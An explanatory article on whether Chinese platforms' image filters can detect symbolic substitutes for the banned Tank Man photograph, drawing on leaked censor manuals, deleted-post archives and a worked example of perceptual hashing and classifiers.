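# Can image filters detect symbolic substitutes for a banned picture?

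## The Tank Man photograph, its substitutes and the question

An image filter is software that checks pictures as users post them and blocks, hides or holds for review the ones a platform does not allow. Social media companies in China use such filters against political pictures, including the photograph of a lone man facing a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing in June 1989. For years, Chinese internet users who cannot post that photograph have posted pictures of other things instead, such as rubber ducks in a row, toy tanks or a candle. Such a picture is a *substitute*, and the banned picture it refers to is its *source image*. Filters have long been able to find copies of a source image. It is harder to say whether they can also find substitutes, including ones that nobody has posted before, and people who know the Chinese system give opposite answers.

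### The photograph

Jeff Widener, a photographer for the Associated Press, took the best-known version of the photograph on 5 June 1989, the day after the army forcibly cleared pro-democracy protesters from the square. He told Domínguez (2014), in *A life-changing photo*, that an American student helped him get past the guards of the Beijing Hotel and that he shot from a fifth-floor balcony at a focal length of 800 millimetres. The photograph shows a man in a white shirt and dark trousers, with a shopping bag in each hand, standing on a wide avenue in the path of four tanks. Nobody has established who he was or what became of him, and both he and the picture are known as Tank Man. Other photographers captured the same confrontation, and Chan interviewed two of them, Arthur Tsang of Reuters and Stuart Franklin of Magnum, for *The other photographers who snapped Tiananmen’s Tank Man*. There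 are therefore several source images, which are similar but not identical.

China bans the photograph because it bans mention of the Tiananmen massacre. According to Xiao (2025), in *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen*, a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, historians' estimates of the dead range from 200 to several thousand, and Beijing has never published a toll. Batke and Edelson, in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, a study of how Chinese platforms police their users, note that the government cannot put the massacre on a public list of forbidden subjects, because the list would remind people of what it wants them to forget. The government still holds companies liable for illegal content, even if they didn't know beforehand that it was illegal. It mostly leaves them to draw up their own lists of banned words and images, so a company that is unsure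 what is forbidden has reason to delete anything that might be. Some platforms also hide a post from everyone except its author, who never learns that it is hidden. Outsiders therefore have no published rules to consult and must work out what the filters catch from leaked papers, vanished posts and tests.

### Four degrees of substitution

Substitutes differ in how much of the source image they keep. An *edited copy* is the source image with something changed. In a 2013 example, shown in The Journal's *Here's why you can't search for 'yellow duck' on a Chinese website*, large yellow ducks replace the tanks, but many of the original pixels around them remain.

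A *restaged scene* is a new picture of recognisable stand-ins. Firstpost's *Chinese netizens commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre using memes* describes one from the Chinese web portal NetEase, whose slide show of old toys for Children's Day on 1 June included the Tank Man scene built in Lego. The picture contains no pixels from Widener's photograph, but a viewer still sees a figure and tanks. Restaged scenes don't always keep the same number of tanks. A Lego version in Internet Monitor's *Culture Memes as Creative Resistance on Tiananmen Square Anniversary* has three, while Widener's frame has four.

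An *abstract analogue* removes the recognisable objects too and keeps only their arrangement. Xiao quotes an example from a training manual for censors at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok: "one banana and four apples in a line". The fruit resembles the photograph only in that one object has four objects of another kind lined up in front of it.

A *conventional symbol* gets its meaning from shared custom and bears no resemblance to the source image. Candles recall the vigil that Hong Kong used to hold every year in Victoria Park, and Quartz's *Rubber ducks and tattoos* reports that Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, removed the candle emoji because so many people used it to mark the anniversary. The number 64 stands for the fourth of June. Internet Monitor's *Tiananmen Square Anniversary* discusses a list of 71 search terms that Weibo blocked in 2013, many of them variations on six,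 four and 1989. Under instructions that China Digital Times (2023) published and attributed to Douyin, official accounts were never to let their count of likes, comments or reposts stand at a "sensitive number".

The boundaries between these degrees are blurred. Internet Monitor also mentions a picture of a cow in front of a line of bulldozers, which got past Weibo's censors in 2013. It contains no person and no tank, but a bulldozer resembles a tank much more than an apple does. Quartz reports that some users used cigarette boxes as the tanks. Only their position in the picture makes the boxes represent tanks.

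Cognitive scientists distinguish *surface similarity*, which is likeness in colour, texture, shape or kind of object, from *relational similarity*, which is likeness in how the parts relate to one another, whatever the parts are. *Relational Visual Similarity* (Nguyen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to computer vision, using the term "attribute similarity" for the first kind. In its example, a row of matches, each burnt further than the last, appears beside bananas at successive stages of ripening. The two rows have little surface similarity but a great deal of relational similarity. An edited copy has both kinds of similarity to its source image. A restaged scene keeps the relations and some of the surface, since a toy tank is still shaped like a tank. An abstract analogue has only relational similarity, and a conventional symbol has neither.

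Success with one degree of substitution is therefore little evidence of success with the next. A filter that catches the duck edit may have matched the road and the man and ignored the ducks, in which case it will miss the Lego scene. A filter that catches the Lego scene may have recognised small tanks, which would not help it detect a version made with fruit. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for content moderators, gives a similar general rule for matching software, which is that content becomes harder to match with confidence the further it moves from the original.

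Once somebody has decided that candles matter, software can find a candle much more easily than a Tank Man made of fruit, so the four degrees do not rank difficulty for every filter. But most candles stand on cakes and dinner tables, and a filter that blocks them all will produce a great many *false alarms*, meaning innocent images that it flags. The filter also could not have learned from the 1989 photograph to look for candles.

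### The kinds of filter

*Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, divides automated moderation tools into two types: matching tools, which compare an upload with already identified content, and predictive tools, which estimate what an unfamiliar upload is. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, makes much the same distinction (CDT, 2021).

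Matching needs a *blocklist*, a stored set of known banned images, and usually a way to reduce each image to a short fingerprint. A *cryptographic hash* is a fingerprint of the file. It changes completely when any part of the file changes, even the metadata a camera stores with the picture, so it finds only exact duplicates. A *perceptual hash* is a fingerprint of the image's appearance. It changes little when the image changes little, so it should survive resizing or a new file format. Perceptual hashing compares images, not the things in them. According to Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

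Filters can also use optical character recognition to extract any words in a picture and check them against a list of banned phrases. *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019), a study of the chat app WeChat by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that WeChat blocked some images for the text in them and others for their visual similarity to images on a blocklist. The Tank Man photograph was among those blocked for visual similarity. Optical character recognition can catch a picture of a duck with a banned slogan on it, but not a picture of a row of apples without any text.

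A *classifier* is a predictive model trained on labelled examples to assign an image to a category, such as "weapon", "nudity" or, in principle, "reference to Tiananmen". What it can recognise depends heavily on the examples its makers gave it.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image, with similar images placed close together. A filter can compare the embedding of an upload with those of banned pictures and flag any that are close. This is still matching, though looser than matching by hash, and what it catches depends on which images the model places close together. Nguyen and colleagues found that widely used embedding models, including CLIP and DINO, group pictures mostly by surface similarity. Such a system places the burning matches near other matches and far from the bananas.

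For their own measure of relational similarity, they used a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and can describe in words what an image shows or means. They chose it because models built only to encode images favour visible attributes, even after further training, and because recognising a relation often requires general knowledge of the world, which a language model has learned from text. A platform could in principle ask such a model whether an upload alludes to a banned event. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) did something similar from the outside in *The party's AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They showed politically sensitive photographs to Chinese and American models and asked each to "explain the likely context, meaning or significance".

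Human reviewers remain part of the system. The livestreaming company Huya, in a filing that Batke and Edelson quote, described automated screening as its first layer of defence and a manual team as its second. Ryan and colleagues concluded from more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for censors that reviewers still supply cultural and political judgement that the software lacks. One employee of a large search engine said a frontline reviewer's load was over 10,000 items a day.

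### Four ways to catch a substitute

If somebody posts a picture of a banana facing four apples and the picture disappears, that could have happened in four different ways.

The picture may already have been on a blocklist. Once censors notice a substitute, they can add it to the list, and an ordinary hash will then find copies. Firstpost reports that they did this with the duck edit. Popular substitutes are few enough to collect by hand. Weiboscope, a University of Hong Kong project that gathers images from Chinese social media, released more than 1,000 Tiananmen-related pictures that users had posted in the first days of June in various years. Quartz counts a little over two dozen derived from Tank Man, the largest group in the set.

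Alternatively, the filter's makers may have trained it on similar substitutes. A classifier that has seen hundreds of labelled rows of ducks, boxes and toys might well flag a row of apples, but it would be generalising from substitutes that people had already found and labelled. Xiao reports that the leaked files contain compilations of text, images and video, and that the ABC understands censors use this material to train AI tools, so this is a realistic possibility. Vision-language models could also have learned from known substitutes, because their training data comes largely from the web, where many articles explain the duck picture.

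The filter may instead have inferred the reference from the arrangement of the fruit. It would use the photograph, or information about it, to detect the same relation between one object and a line of others. Only this explanation involves generalising from the banned picture alone.

Finally, a substitute may have been caught because of its date, its caption or the account that posted it, or because a person recognized what it meant. On the eve of the anniversary in 2022, the livestream of Li Jiaqi, a well-known salesman, cut out shortly after a tank-shaped cake appeared on screen, according to China Digital Times. The cake had no lone man and no column of tanks, and on another date it might have passed as just a cake, though it is hard to be sure. Liu Lipeng, a former content moderator at Weibo, told Xiao that even before there was AI, censors had to flag any objects lined up like the tanks,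 so people could apply that rule without the software.

All four look the same to the person who posted the fruit. To tell them apart, a tester needs a substitute that has never been online, posted without a caption from an unremarkable account in a month other than June. It has to disappear before a reviewer could have opened it. The tester should also post the same banana and apples in a bowl. If that picture disappears too, the filter has learned something about fruit or that account, and the arrangement didn't cause the removal. Even if the substitute has never been online, the filter may have been trained on similar pictures, and only the people who built it can say for certain.

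The two opposing answers both come from Xiao's report. Lennon Chang, a cyber-risk expert at Deakin University in Australia, says that "the algorithm has learned the pattern", so replacing the man and the tanks with fruit no longer helps. Liu says that human creativity can still beat AI censors many times over. These views are partly compatible, because Chang is talking about one arrangement and Liu about people who can drop it and invent another. A filter might recognize every possible row of fruit and still miss a new kind of substitute. Chang's claim also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the filter learned the pattern from a large set of labelled substitutes, so he is right in a sense, but the result depended heavily on the examples the censors had collected. On the strong reading, the filter learned to recognize substitutes from the photograph alone.

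## Leaked manuals, censors' accounts and deleted posts

The banana and the four apples both come from one 2022 training manual for censors working on Douyin. The manual is part of more than 230 pages of censorship instructions that Chinese platforms prepared and people in the industry passed to the ABC. Xiao reports that the platforms meant the instructions for multi-channel networks, companies that manage the accounts of many video creators. The readers had to decide whether a video was safe to leave online and did not need to know how the filter worked.

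### The Douyin manual

The manual labels the Tank Man photograph a "subversive picture". By Xiao's account, it also warns that an algorithm designed to pick up references to the massacre could instantly flag any visual metaphor resembling one man facing four tanks, especially in the first week of June. Xiao puts only the fruit in quotation marks and paraphrases the part about the algorithm. The word "could" doesn't show how often the filter works, since it would be accurate whether the filter catches one row of fruit in a hundred or all of them.

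A manual like this records what a company wants to happen. Xiao reports no detection rate from it, and no test of the software on a row of fruit. Douyin also had a reason to exaggerate. If the people who manage video creators believe the software can recognise any metaphor, they will turn down risky videos themselves, and the platform won't have to find them.

The fruit picture printed with Xiao's article is credited to an ABC graphic artist, and its caption repeats that such a picture "could be flagged". Xiao doesn't report that anyone tested it by posting it to Douyin, so it isn't evidence either. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), a statement for the 37th anniversary of the massacre, repeated the example but credited the ABC, so the example still has only one source.

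It is also unclear what happens to a picture once the algorithm has flagged it. Xiao writes that every post first goes through a "machine review". A video that gains traction or matches sensitive patterns then enters what the documents call a "traffic pool", from which it may go up through four levels of human checks. If flagging a picture only means sending it to a person, then a crude filter that picks out anything arranged in a row would be enough to make the manual's warning true, and the reviewers would work out what the picture meant. But one internal memo to staff reads "Delete first. Review later.", so a flagged picture may disappear before anyone looks at it. Xiao also notes that instructions to censors can change daily, and a manual from 2022 is a poor guide to the software that Douyin runs now.

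Lennon Chang, who says the algorithm has learned the pattern, told Xiao that AI had made it far more feasible to censor visual and symbolic references in real time. He names computer vision, natural language processing and real-time filtering, but these are broad categories, and a platform could use all three without being able to connect fruit with tanks. Xiao's article mentions no experiment or inside knowledge behind Chang's statement, so it is an informed opinion about what such systems can do.

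Liu Lipeng was a censor at Weibo. He calls the weeks before the anniversary "censorship season", when all staff are on duty and nobody may make a mistake. He says censors had to flag objects arranged in parallel "before there was AI", so the manual's rule about rows began as an instruction to people. When a censor couldn't make sense of a picture, he says, the team discussed it in a group chat. Years of such decisions would have left the platforms with many labelled pictures of rows, which could be used to train a classifier. Liu's account therefore gives some support to the weak reading of Chang's claim, that the software learned from substitutes people had already caught. But Liu has left Weibo, so his account is better evidence about the old rule than about the current software. He is confident that people will keep outwitting the software, but he bases this on his years as a censor and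 gives no recent example.

A second leak shows that Douyin was still asking people to look for rows of objects a year after the manual. Under instructions from June 2023 that China Digital Times attributed to the company, holders of official accounts had to keep many things out of their comment sections, including lit candle emojis, tanks, old photographs with a "throwback feel", several Hong Kong singers and actors, and pictures of "objects lined up in a row". If necessary, they were to close comments altogether until the restrictions ended. If Douyin's filter had reliably caught rows of objects, the company would have had little reason to enlist account holders, though it may have wanted a second safeguard in a week when one miss could get the platform suspended. China Digital Times cautions that officials sometimes pass such directives on orally, so the exact wording may differ.

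### How much the software does

Censors disagree about how much of their work software can do. In 2019, shortly before the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown, Reuters interviewed staff at Weibo, Baidu and ByteDance, which owns Douyin. Two ByteDance employees said that their company had largely automated the censorship of Tiananmen and that its systems rejected posts alluding to the dates, names and images of 1989, according to the Reuters report carried by Japan Today, *China's robot censors crank up as Tiananmen anniversary nears*. One interviewee said that four years earlier people had still had to remove Tiananmen images, "but now the artificial intelligence is very accurate". Another employee compared the AI to a scalpel and a human to a machete.

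These statements are stronger than anything in Liu's account, but they are about images of Tiananmen, and nobody in the Reuters report mentions ducks or fruit. A censor admitted that the filters sometimes blocked tourists' present-day snapshots of the square by mistake. Such snapshots share buildings, paving and sky with the photographs of 1989, so the software had probably learned what the place looks like. A row of apples on a kitchen table doesn't have this surface similarity to the photographs.

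Batke and Edelson quote a worker at a large Chinese search engine, interviewed in 2024, who said that AI blocks a lot of content by keyword before any reviewer sees it, but that "machines can only moderate obvious content, while humans can detect subtleties". The worker has a job to defend, and a search engine handles mostly text, so the quote is limited evidence about image filters. Job advertisements support the worker's view, however. Batke and Edelson cite research published by the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom. The research counted more than 1.7 million advertisements for censorship work between 2015 and 2022, and found no evidence that breakthroughs in text or image analysis had much effect on hiring. If filters had become able to interpret symbols in those years, platforms should have needed fewer reviewers, unless growth in posts offset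 the reduction.

Ryan and colleagues collected a much smaller sample of job advertisements for 2025. They give its size as "more than 100" in one place and as 100 in another. Employers wanted recruits with "political acumen" and a keen eye for online trends. The job has low status. Most advertisements asked for little more than a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills, and the most common salary was between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about 420 to 840 US dollars).

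The advertisements also asked reviewers to help "optimise" the software. Reviewers report its false alarms and misses, and tell the engineers about new slang and coded references. Their managers set up the channels for these reports and try to anticipate the next meme.

Baidu sells other companies moderation tools that combine automated screening with human review. Its Content Censoring Platform screens images, text, audio, video and livestreams, estimates the probability that each item breaks the rules, and blocks it, slows its spread or puts it in a queue depending on that probability. The companion Human–Machine Review Platform sorts items into high-risk and standard queues for reviewers, who deal with satire and coded speech, and uses their decisions to train the models. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, sells a similar service called Tianyu to smaller firms. Another Tencent system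 gives each user a risk score based on behaviour and increases penalties for repeat offenders. These details come from the companies' own product descriptions, and Ryan and colleagues report no figures on how well any of these systems handles symbolic pictures.

Even so, the descriptions show how a filter could learn to recognise rows of fruit. Suppose somebody posts the first picture of a banana facing four apples. The classifier gives it a low probability and lets it through. The picture spreads, a reviewer labels it as a reference to Tiananmen, and the label goes into the next round of training. A similar picture will then get a somewhat higher score. After many rounds, Chang's claim could be true on its weak reading. The number of new kinds of row the classifier caught would also depend on the company's threshold. A low threshold would catch more of them, but it would also block many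 photographs of market stalls.

Tencent's risk scores make it harder to test the filters by posting images. Two users could upload the same picture of fruit and get different results because of what each had posted before.

Much of the spending on automation is due to the volume of posts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI tools, including image recognition, as the number of Chinese internet users grew to 1.05 billion by 2023 and reviewers could no longer keep up. Platforms can reduce the reviewers' workload by automating common cases such as pornography and violence, which the censors in the Reuters report said made up most of what they removed. Symbolic rows of fruit are rare, so a company could leave them to its reviewers without falling behind.

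Chinese officials may know the detection rates that the leaked papers lack. Batke and Edelson found in government purchasing records that in 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop an automated system that was meant to post illicit material to the platforms and measure their responses in real time. Batke and Edelson don't say whether that material included substitutes, and they give no results.

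### The duck picture and the Weiboscope archive

Deleted posts show what platforms did, but rarely how they did it. According to SBS's *'Big Yellow Duck' search banned on Tiananmen anniversary*, Weibo responded to the 2013 duck picture partly by blocking searches for "big yellow duck" on 4 June of that year. It also blocked searches for "June 4" and even "today". These keyword blocks acted on the words people typed into the search box, so the software didn't have to recognise a duck, a tank or a line. Weibo's staff may have chosen this method because they couldn't count on finding every copy of the picture, or simply because they wanted to stop people looking for it.

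SBS also reports that a version of the scene made with Angry Birds characters circulated briefly on Weibo before it disappeared, and that NetEase took down its Lego scene. Nobody outside the companies knows whether software or a person found these pictures. SBS says images of this kind are harder for automatic censors to detect than text.

Charlie Smith, a pseudonymous co-founder of GreatFire.org, which campaigns against Chinese internet censorship, told CNN in 2019 that the yellow rubber duck, "in whatever context, was doomed to the blacklist forever". He was probably exaggerating. But if Weibo did start to remove every rubber duck, it was filtering for the object rather than the arrangement that evoked the banned picture. Such a filter would block a photograph of a rubber duck in a child's bath but miss a row of apples arranged the same way as the ducks.

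The largest public collection of such deletions is Weiboscope, the University of Hong Kong archive. Fu King-wa, who runs it, explained how it works in the South China Morning Post's *The art of getting Tiananmen Square crackdown onto Chinese social media*. Since 2011 his team had tracked 50,000 Weibo accounts it considered influential, including those of journalists, lawyers and academics, and another 50,000 chosen at random. A program found more than 700,000 posts that had vanished from these accounts for various reasons, including 1,256 pictures related to June 4. A little over two dozen of those pictures, about one in fifty, are Tank Man derivatives. One restages the scene with four rubber ducks advancing on a miniature human figure. It is a different picture from the edited copy with the giant ducks, although both are often called the duck picture.

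Fu thinks people did some of the censoring. He said a computer program can pick out obvious words and elements, but many of the pictures look harmless, and a censor would need to know the events and famous scenes of 1989 to see the message in them. His archive includes photographs of the rock singer Cui Jian, who visited the students in the square. The South China Morning Post's *Anything from rubber ducks to iPads are being used* reports that the archive also includes a set of mahjong tiles and an iPad with 64 gigabytes of storage. Fu's argument is reasonable, but he inferred the method from the pictures because he could not watch the censors at work. His argument also applies only to the first removal of each picture, because once a person had spotted the iPad, for example, a blocklist could have caught every later copy.

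How quickly a post was removed might help show whether software or a person removed it. The article about iPads gives removal times of seconds for pictures and phrases in general, while Quartz gives minutes or hours for the posts that Fu collected. Neither gives a time for a particular substitute, so we can't tell from these figures which substitutes software caught.

Weiboscope can only record posts that became visible, so its archive is missing any substitutes that Weibo's software rejected at upload. The pictures in the archive had either passed a check at upload or appeared before any check took place, which makes it more likely that people, or a blocklist updated during the day, removed them later.

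The substitutes that nobody removed are missing too. Weibo users may have posted thirty rows of household objects in a given June or three thousand, and without that number nobody can calculate the censors' success rate from the two dozen deletions. Fu's team could in principle go back through the posts that stayed up on the same accounts, but they would have to recognise the substitutes themselves and would probably miss the best-disguised ones too. The 2013 picture of a cow facing a line of bulldozers is a known survivor only because somebody noticed it and wrote about it.

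### Books, swans and candles

Some of the removed pictures were very abstract. CNN lists a line of books approaching a cigarette packet, a swan in front of an oncoming truck, and a grasshopper in front of a tyre. The picture of the books closely resembles the Douyin manual's example of a banana and apples, and a platform had removed it by 2019, three years before the date of the manual. This makes the manual's example more plausible, since Chinese censors do take down pictures of this sort.

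The other two pictures, of a swan and a grasshopper, make it less likely that software worked out the reference by itself. Neither contains a row, so a filter that had learned to look for one thing facing four others would miss them. They share with the photograph only the idea of a small, unprotected creature in the path of a machine. A person who knows the photograph can see that at once, especially in early June. CNN gives no captions or dates for the three removals, so a comment under the picture may also have given the reference away. Weiboscope's deleted pictures also include Goya's painting *The Third of May 1808*, in which soldiers aim their rifles at a man in a white shirt. CNN notes that the painting resembles Tank Man in sentiment and composition. A viewer who knew both works could have made that connection, but the user who posted the painting could also have made it in a remark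 about Beijing, which alone might have been enough to trigger a keyword filter.

Conventional symbols are easier to sort by the method needed to detect them. The candle emoji is a text character, so Weibo could remove it from the menu or block it like a forbidden word. Detecting a photograph of a candle takes an image classifier or a person. Global Voices' *An ice cream treat exposes the paradoxical nature of June 4th censorship* (2022) lists images of candles among the things that platforms block around the date, along with "64", "89" and "May 35" (4 June counted as the thirty-fifth day of May). The guidelines leaked to the ABC also bar candles and flowers. Of these, only the text and numbers can certainly be blocked without image recognition. WeChat's payment service, which at one time blocked transfers of 89.64 or 64.89 yuan, did not need it either. The method is less clear for deleted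 pictures of playing cards that spelled out 8964, because either text-recognition software or a person could have found the digits.

### An ice cream, two hurdlers and June 2026

Li Jiaqi's livestream of 3 June 2022 is the most closely reported of the individual cases. The show ended abruptly that evening after Li and his co-host presented a Viennetta, a layered ice cream from the British brand Wall's that some reports call a cake. Gan (2022), in *China censored a top livestreamer on the eve of June 4*, describes Oreo cookies along its sides and what looked like a chocolate ball and a chocolate stick on top, which together suggested wheels, a turret and a gun. AP's *'Tank' Cake Snafu Raises Questions in China* confirms that the stream was cut short. Li told his followers on Weibo that his team was fixing a "technical glitch" and, two hours later, that the equipment had failed. He missed his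 next show and did not return for three months.

A classifier trained to find tanks might have reacted to the ice cream's outline. But Li was the country's leading sales presenter, with 60 million followers on Taobao, the shopping site that carried the show, and somebody may well have been watching him on that particular evening. The reports don't establish whether a person or a machine stopped the show, and a machine would only have had to recognise the shape of a tank. By the following Monday, a search for Li's name on Taobao no longer gave relevant results, which looks like a keyword block. Eric Liu, an analyst at China Digital Times, said Weibo couldn't ban the name outright without drawing more attention to the affair, so it needed a large number of people to check posts that mentioned Li by hand.

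A photograph of two hurdlers is better evidence about numbers, because it was taken in October, far from the 4 June anniversary. It shows Lin Yuwei, who ran in lane 6, hugging Wu Yanni, who ran in lane 4, after the women's 100 metres hurdles final at the 2023 Asian Games in Hangzhou, with the 6 and 4 side by side. Radio Free Asia's *China deletes photo of embracing runners evoking '6/4' Tiananmen* reports that the picture had disappeared from several official news sites, including that of the state broadcaster CCTV, by the evening of Tuesday 3 October. Mothership (2023) argues that Western media made too much of this, because Chinese state media had also published the image, and says that CCTV posted it on Weibo on 1 October. The two accounts can both be true if some editors took the picture down and others left it up.

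Automatic removal seems unlikely. Software that reads digits in images could have found a 6 and a 4 within a second of the upload, but the picture stayed on CCTV's own site for up to two days. That delay fits much better with editors noticing the coincidence late, perhaps after readers pointed it out. Nobody had intended the photograph as a reference, so only viewers who knew the date could see one in it.

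*六四37周年* ("37 years since June Fourth"), published for the June 2026 anniversary in the newsletter of the group Human Rights in China (hrichina, 2026), lists many incidents. In one, the British embassy in Beijing posted a sixteen-second film on Weibo that included footage of Tank Man and the melody of the Internationale. The film soon disappeared, and Weibo restricted the embassy's account. This doesn't show whether filters can detect substitutes, because the film used the original footage. Matching software could have found it, or any reviewer assigned to watch the embassies that day.

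Most of the other incidents involve numbers and words. Three diners splitting a 192-yuan bill reportedly could not transfer 64 yuan each on WeChat. Another user said that a post about running 6.4 kilometres had been deleted or hidden from other users' feeds. Users of QQ Music, a streaming service, could not share Taylor Swift's album *1989*. Because 4 June fell on a Thursday, jokes about KFC's "Crazy Thursday" promotion were reportedly restricted too. None of the incidents involves a picture of objects in a row. A list of forbidden numbers and words would explain those described here, to the extent that the reports are accurate. The newsletter presents several of them as users' own accounts, and a payment can fail for many reasons.

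Several platforms took the blunter measure of disabling features that month. QQ, WeChat, Douyin and the shopping site Pinduoduo suspended changes to user profiles, and Baidu's file-storage service temporarily suspended file sharing. The social game *Sky*, in which players collect candles, paused some of its functions. A platform that trusted its filter to catch symbolic profile pictures would have had less reason to block all profile changes, although the suspension also kept out names and slogans that a word list might have missed.

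## What each kind of filter compares

Unlike a platform that suspends every profile change, a filter that lets most pictures through has to tell pictures apart, using only what it computes from each one. Four test pictures show how filters differ: the Tank Man photograph, a slightly brightened copy, the edit with ducks in place of the tanks, and one banana facing four apples. A Facebook diagram reproduced in Hypha's *Similarity at scale* arranges the methods by depth, from comparing exact bits, through perceptual hashes, to machine learning. The deeper methods tolerate more change but take more computing time, so a platform with many uploads has a reason to run the shallow ones first.

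### Cryptographic hashes

MD5, an old but still common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into 128 bits, usually written as 32 characters. Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* applies it to text files that contain a single line. The hash of the line "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" begins 7b2cc72c. Changing the first letter to lowercase produces a hash that begins 6df033f2. The two hashes differ in 65 of their 128 bits, about as many as two random strings would. The number of matching bits therefore doesn't show how similar two files are, and the only useful comparison is whether their hashes are identical.

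If the blocklist holds the MD5 hash of the Tank Man file, an untouched copy of the file matches. The brightened copy, the duck edit and the fruit don't match, and their hashes don't show that the brightened copy is almost the same picture while the fruit is a completely different one. But the filter will almost never block an innocent picture by mistake.

### An average hash, worked by hand

The average hash is one of the simplest perceptual hashes. Documentation hosted by Mintlify credits it to Neal Krawetz, who described it in the post "Looks Like It". According to a page on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software for the Go programming language, the usual version shrinks the picture to an 8×8 greyscale grid and produces 64 bits, one for each cell. A bit is 1 if its cell is brighter than the grid's average and 0 otherwise. A 4×4 grid works the same way and is small enough to check by hand.

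Greyscale conversion matters here, because it decides how bright a duck or an apple is. One common formula, which Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018) tested on WeChat along with two others, is

brightness = 0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b

where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 255. Pure yellow comes out at 226 and pure red at 76, so yellow ducks are bright and red apples are dark.

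The brightness values in the table are invented, and slashes separate the rows of the grid. In the photograph, the tanks form a dark diagonal across a pale road. The fruit lies on a white tabletop, with the four apples spread over three cells.

| Picture | Brightness of the 16 cells | Mean | Hash | Bits that differ from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 175 170 45 40 / 180 55 45 175 / 60 50 175 185 / 185 170 190 180 | 130 | 1100 1001 0011 1111 | 0 |
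| Brightened copy | every cell 20 higher | 150 | 1100 1001 0011 1111 | 0 |
| Duck edit | 175 170 90 85 / 180 190 105 175 / 190 195 175 185 / 185 170 190 180 | 165 | 1100 1101 1111 1111 | 3 |
| Banana and apples | 215 220 215 220 / 215 210 205 210 / 190 80 75 85 / 210 200 200 210 | 185 | 1111 1111 1000 1111 | 7 |

Brightening the picture evenly raises every cell and the mean by the same amount, so no bit changes. But gamma correction, which lightens some tones more than others, can move the mean past some of the cells and flip their bits, according to another page on pkg.go.dev. The man in this example has no effect on the hash because he is too small to bring the average of the bottom left cell, where he stands, below the mean.

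The duck edit differs in three bits, where large bright ducks have replaced dark tanks. The hash depends only on brightness, so it would not change if the ducks were as dark as the tanks. If the ducks filled all six tank cells at a brightness of 200, the mean would rise to about 187, nearly all the road would fall below it, and 15 of the 16 bits would differ even though the road had not changed. According to the same page on pkg.go.dev, an average hash will probably fail if somebody has added text or spliced in a head, and replacing the tanks with a row of giant ducks is a bigger change than either.

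The filter treats two hashes as a match if the number of differing bits is no higher than a set threshold. A threshold of three catches the duck edit. But 697 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit hashes, about one in 94, lie within three bits of the photograph's, so a real platform would get far too many accidental matches. A threshold of seven would also catch the fruit, but it would match 40 per cent of all possible hashes. Farid describes the same trade-off, in which a looser threshold finds more variants of the original but also more unrelated pictures.

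Unrelated images differ in about half their bits. If each hash has a 1 in a given position half the time, independently of the other, the four combinations are equally likely, and the bits differ in two of them. For 16 bits, that gives an expected distance of eight. The photograph's hash has ten 1s and the fruit's has thirteen, which lowers the expected distance to 6.75. The actual distance is seven, about what chance would produce, so arranging the apples in a row like the tanks has not made the hashes more similar.

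Longer hashes leave a wider gap between altered copies and unrelated images. According to a software page on pkg.go.dev, two images whose 64-bit average hashes differ by 1 to 10 bits may be variations of each other, while those that differ by more than 10 are probably different images. If each bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated images would come within 10 bits of each other about once in 100 million comparisons.

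The bits are not always independent, though. *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023) compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The pairs differed on average in 50.0 per cent of their bits with PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Facebook, and in 49.2 per cent with Blockhash, which uses the average of each block of the picture. Both averages fit the coin-toss model, but only PDQ's spread does. Independent bits would give a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, while PDQ's was 3.2 and Blockhash's 7.9. Neighbouring blocks of a photograph are often light or dark together, which probably explains much of the difference. The closest pair under Blockhash differed in only two of 256 bits, although a collection of a million photographs may well contain some near-duplicates.

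Other perceptual hashes ignore other changes. One that Farid uses as a teaching example divides the picture into 36 blocks and stores the average red, green and blue of each, for a list of 108 numbers. It compares two pictures by the straight-line distance between their lists. Raising every number by 20 produces a distance of 20 × √108, or about 208, so the brightened copy that matched perfectly under the average hash would match here only with a generous threshold.

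These methods all compare places in the frame. Flipping the photograph left to right, so that the man faces the tanks from the other side, changes eight of the toy hash's 16 bits. The mirror image is then further from the photograph than the fruit is, although it shows the same man, tanks and confrontation. A dark scarf lying diagonally across a pale floor could match all 16 bits. Hash matching still works well for finding copies, and Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services use it against intimate images shared without consent. But no threshold will make hash matching detect a restaged scene or an abstract analogue, except by accident.

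### Classifiers and their examples

A classifier has no stored picture to compare the upload with. It turns the picture x into a list of measurements φ(x), known as features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b. A function σ then squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A large positive total gives a probability near 1, and a large negative total gives one near 0. During training, software adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for examples labelled as banned and low for those labelled as innocent. If the filter blocks every image with p above 0.5, the boundary is where w·φ(x) + b equals zero, and its position depends on the labelled examples.

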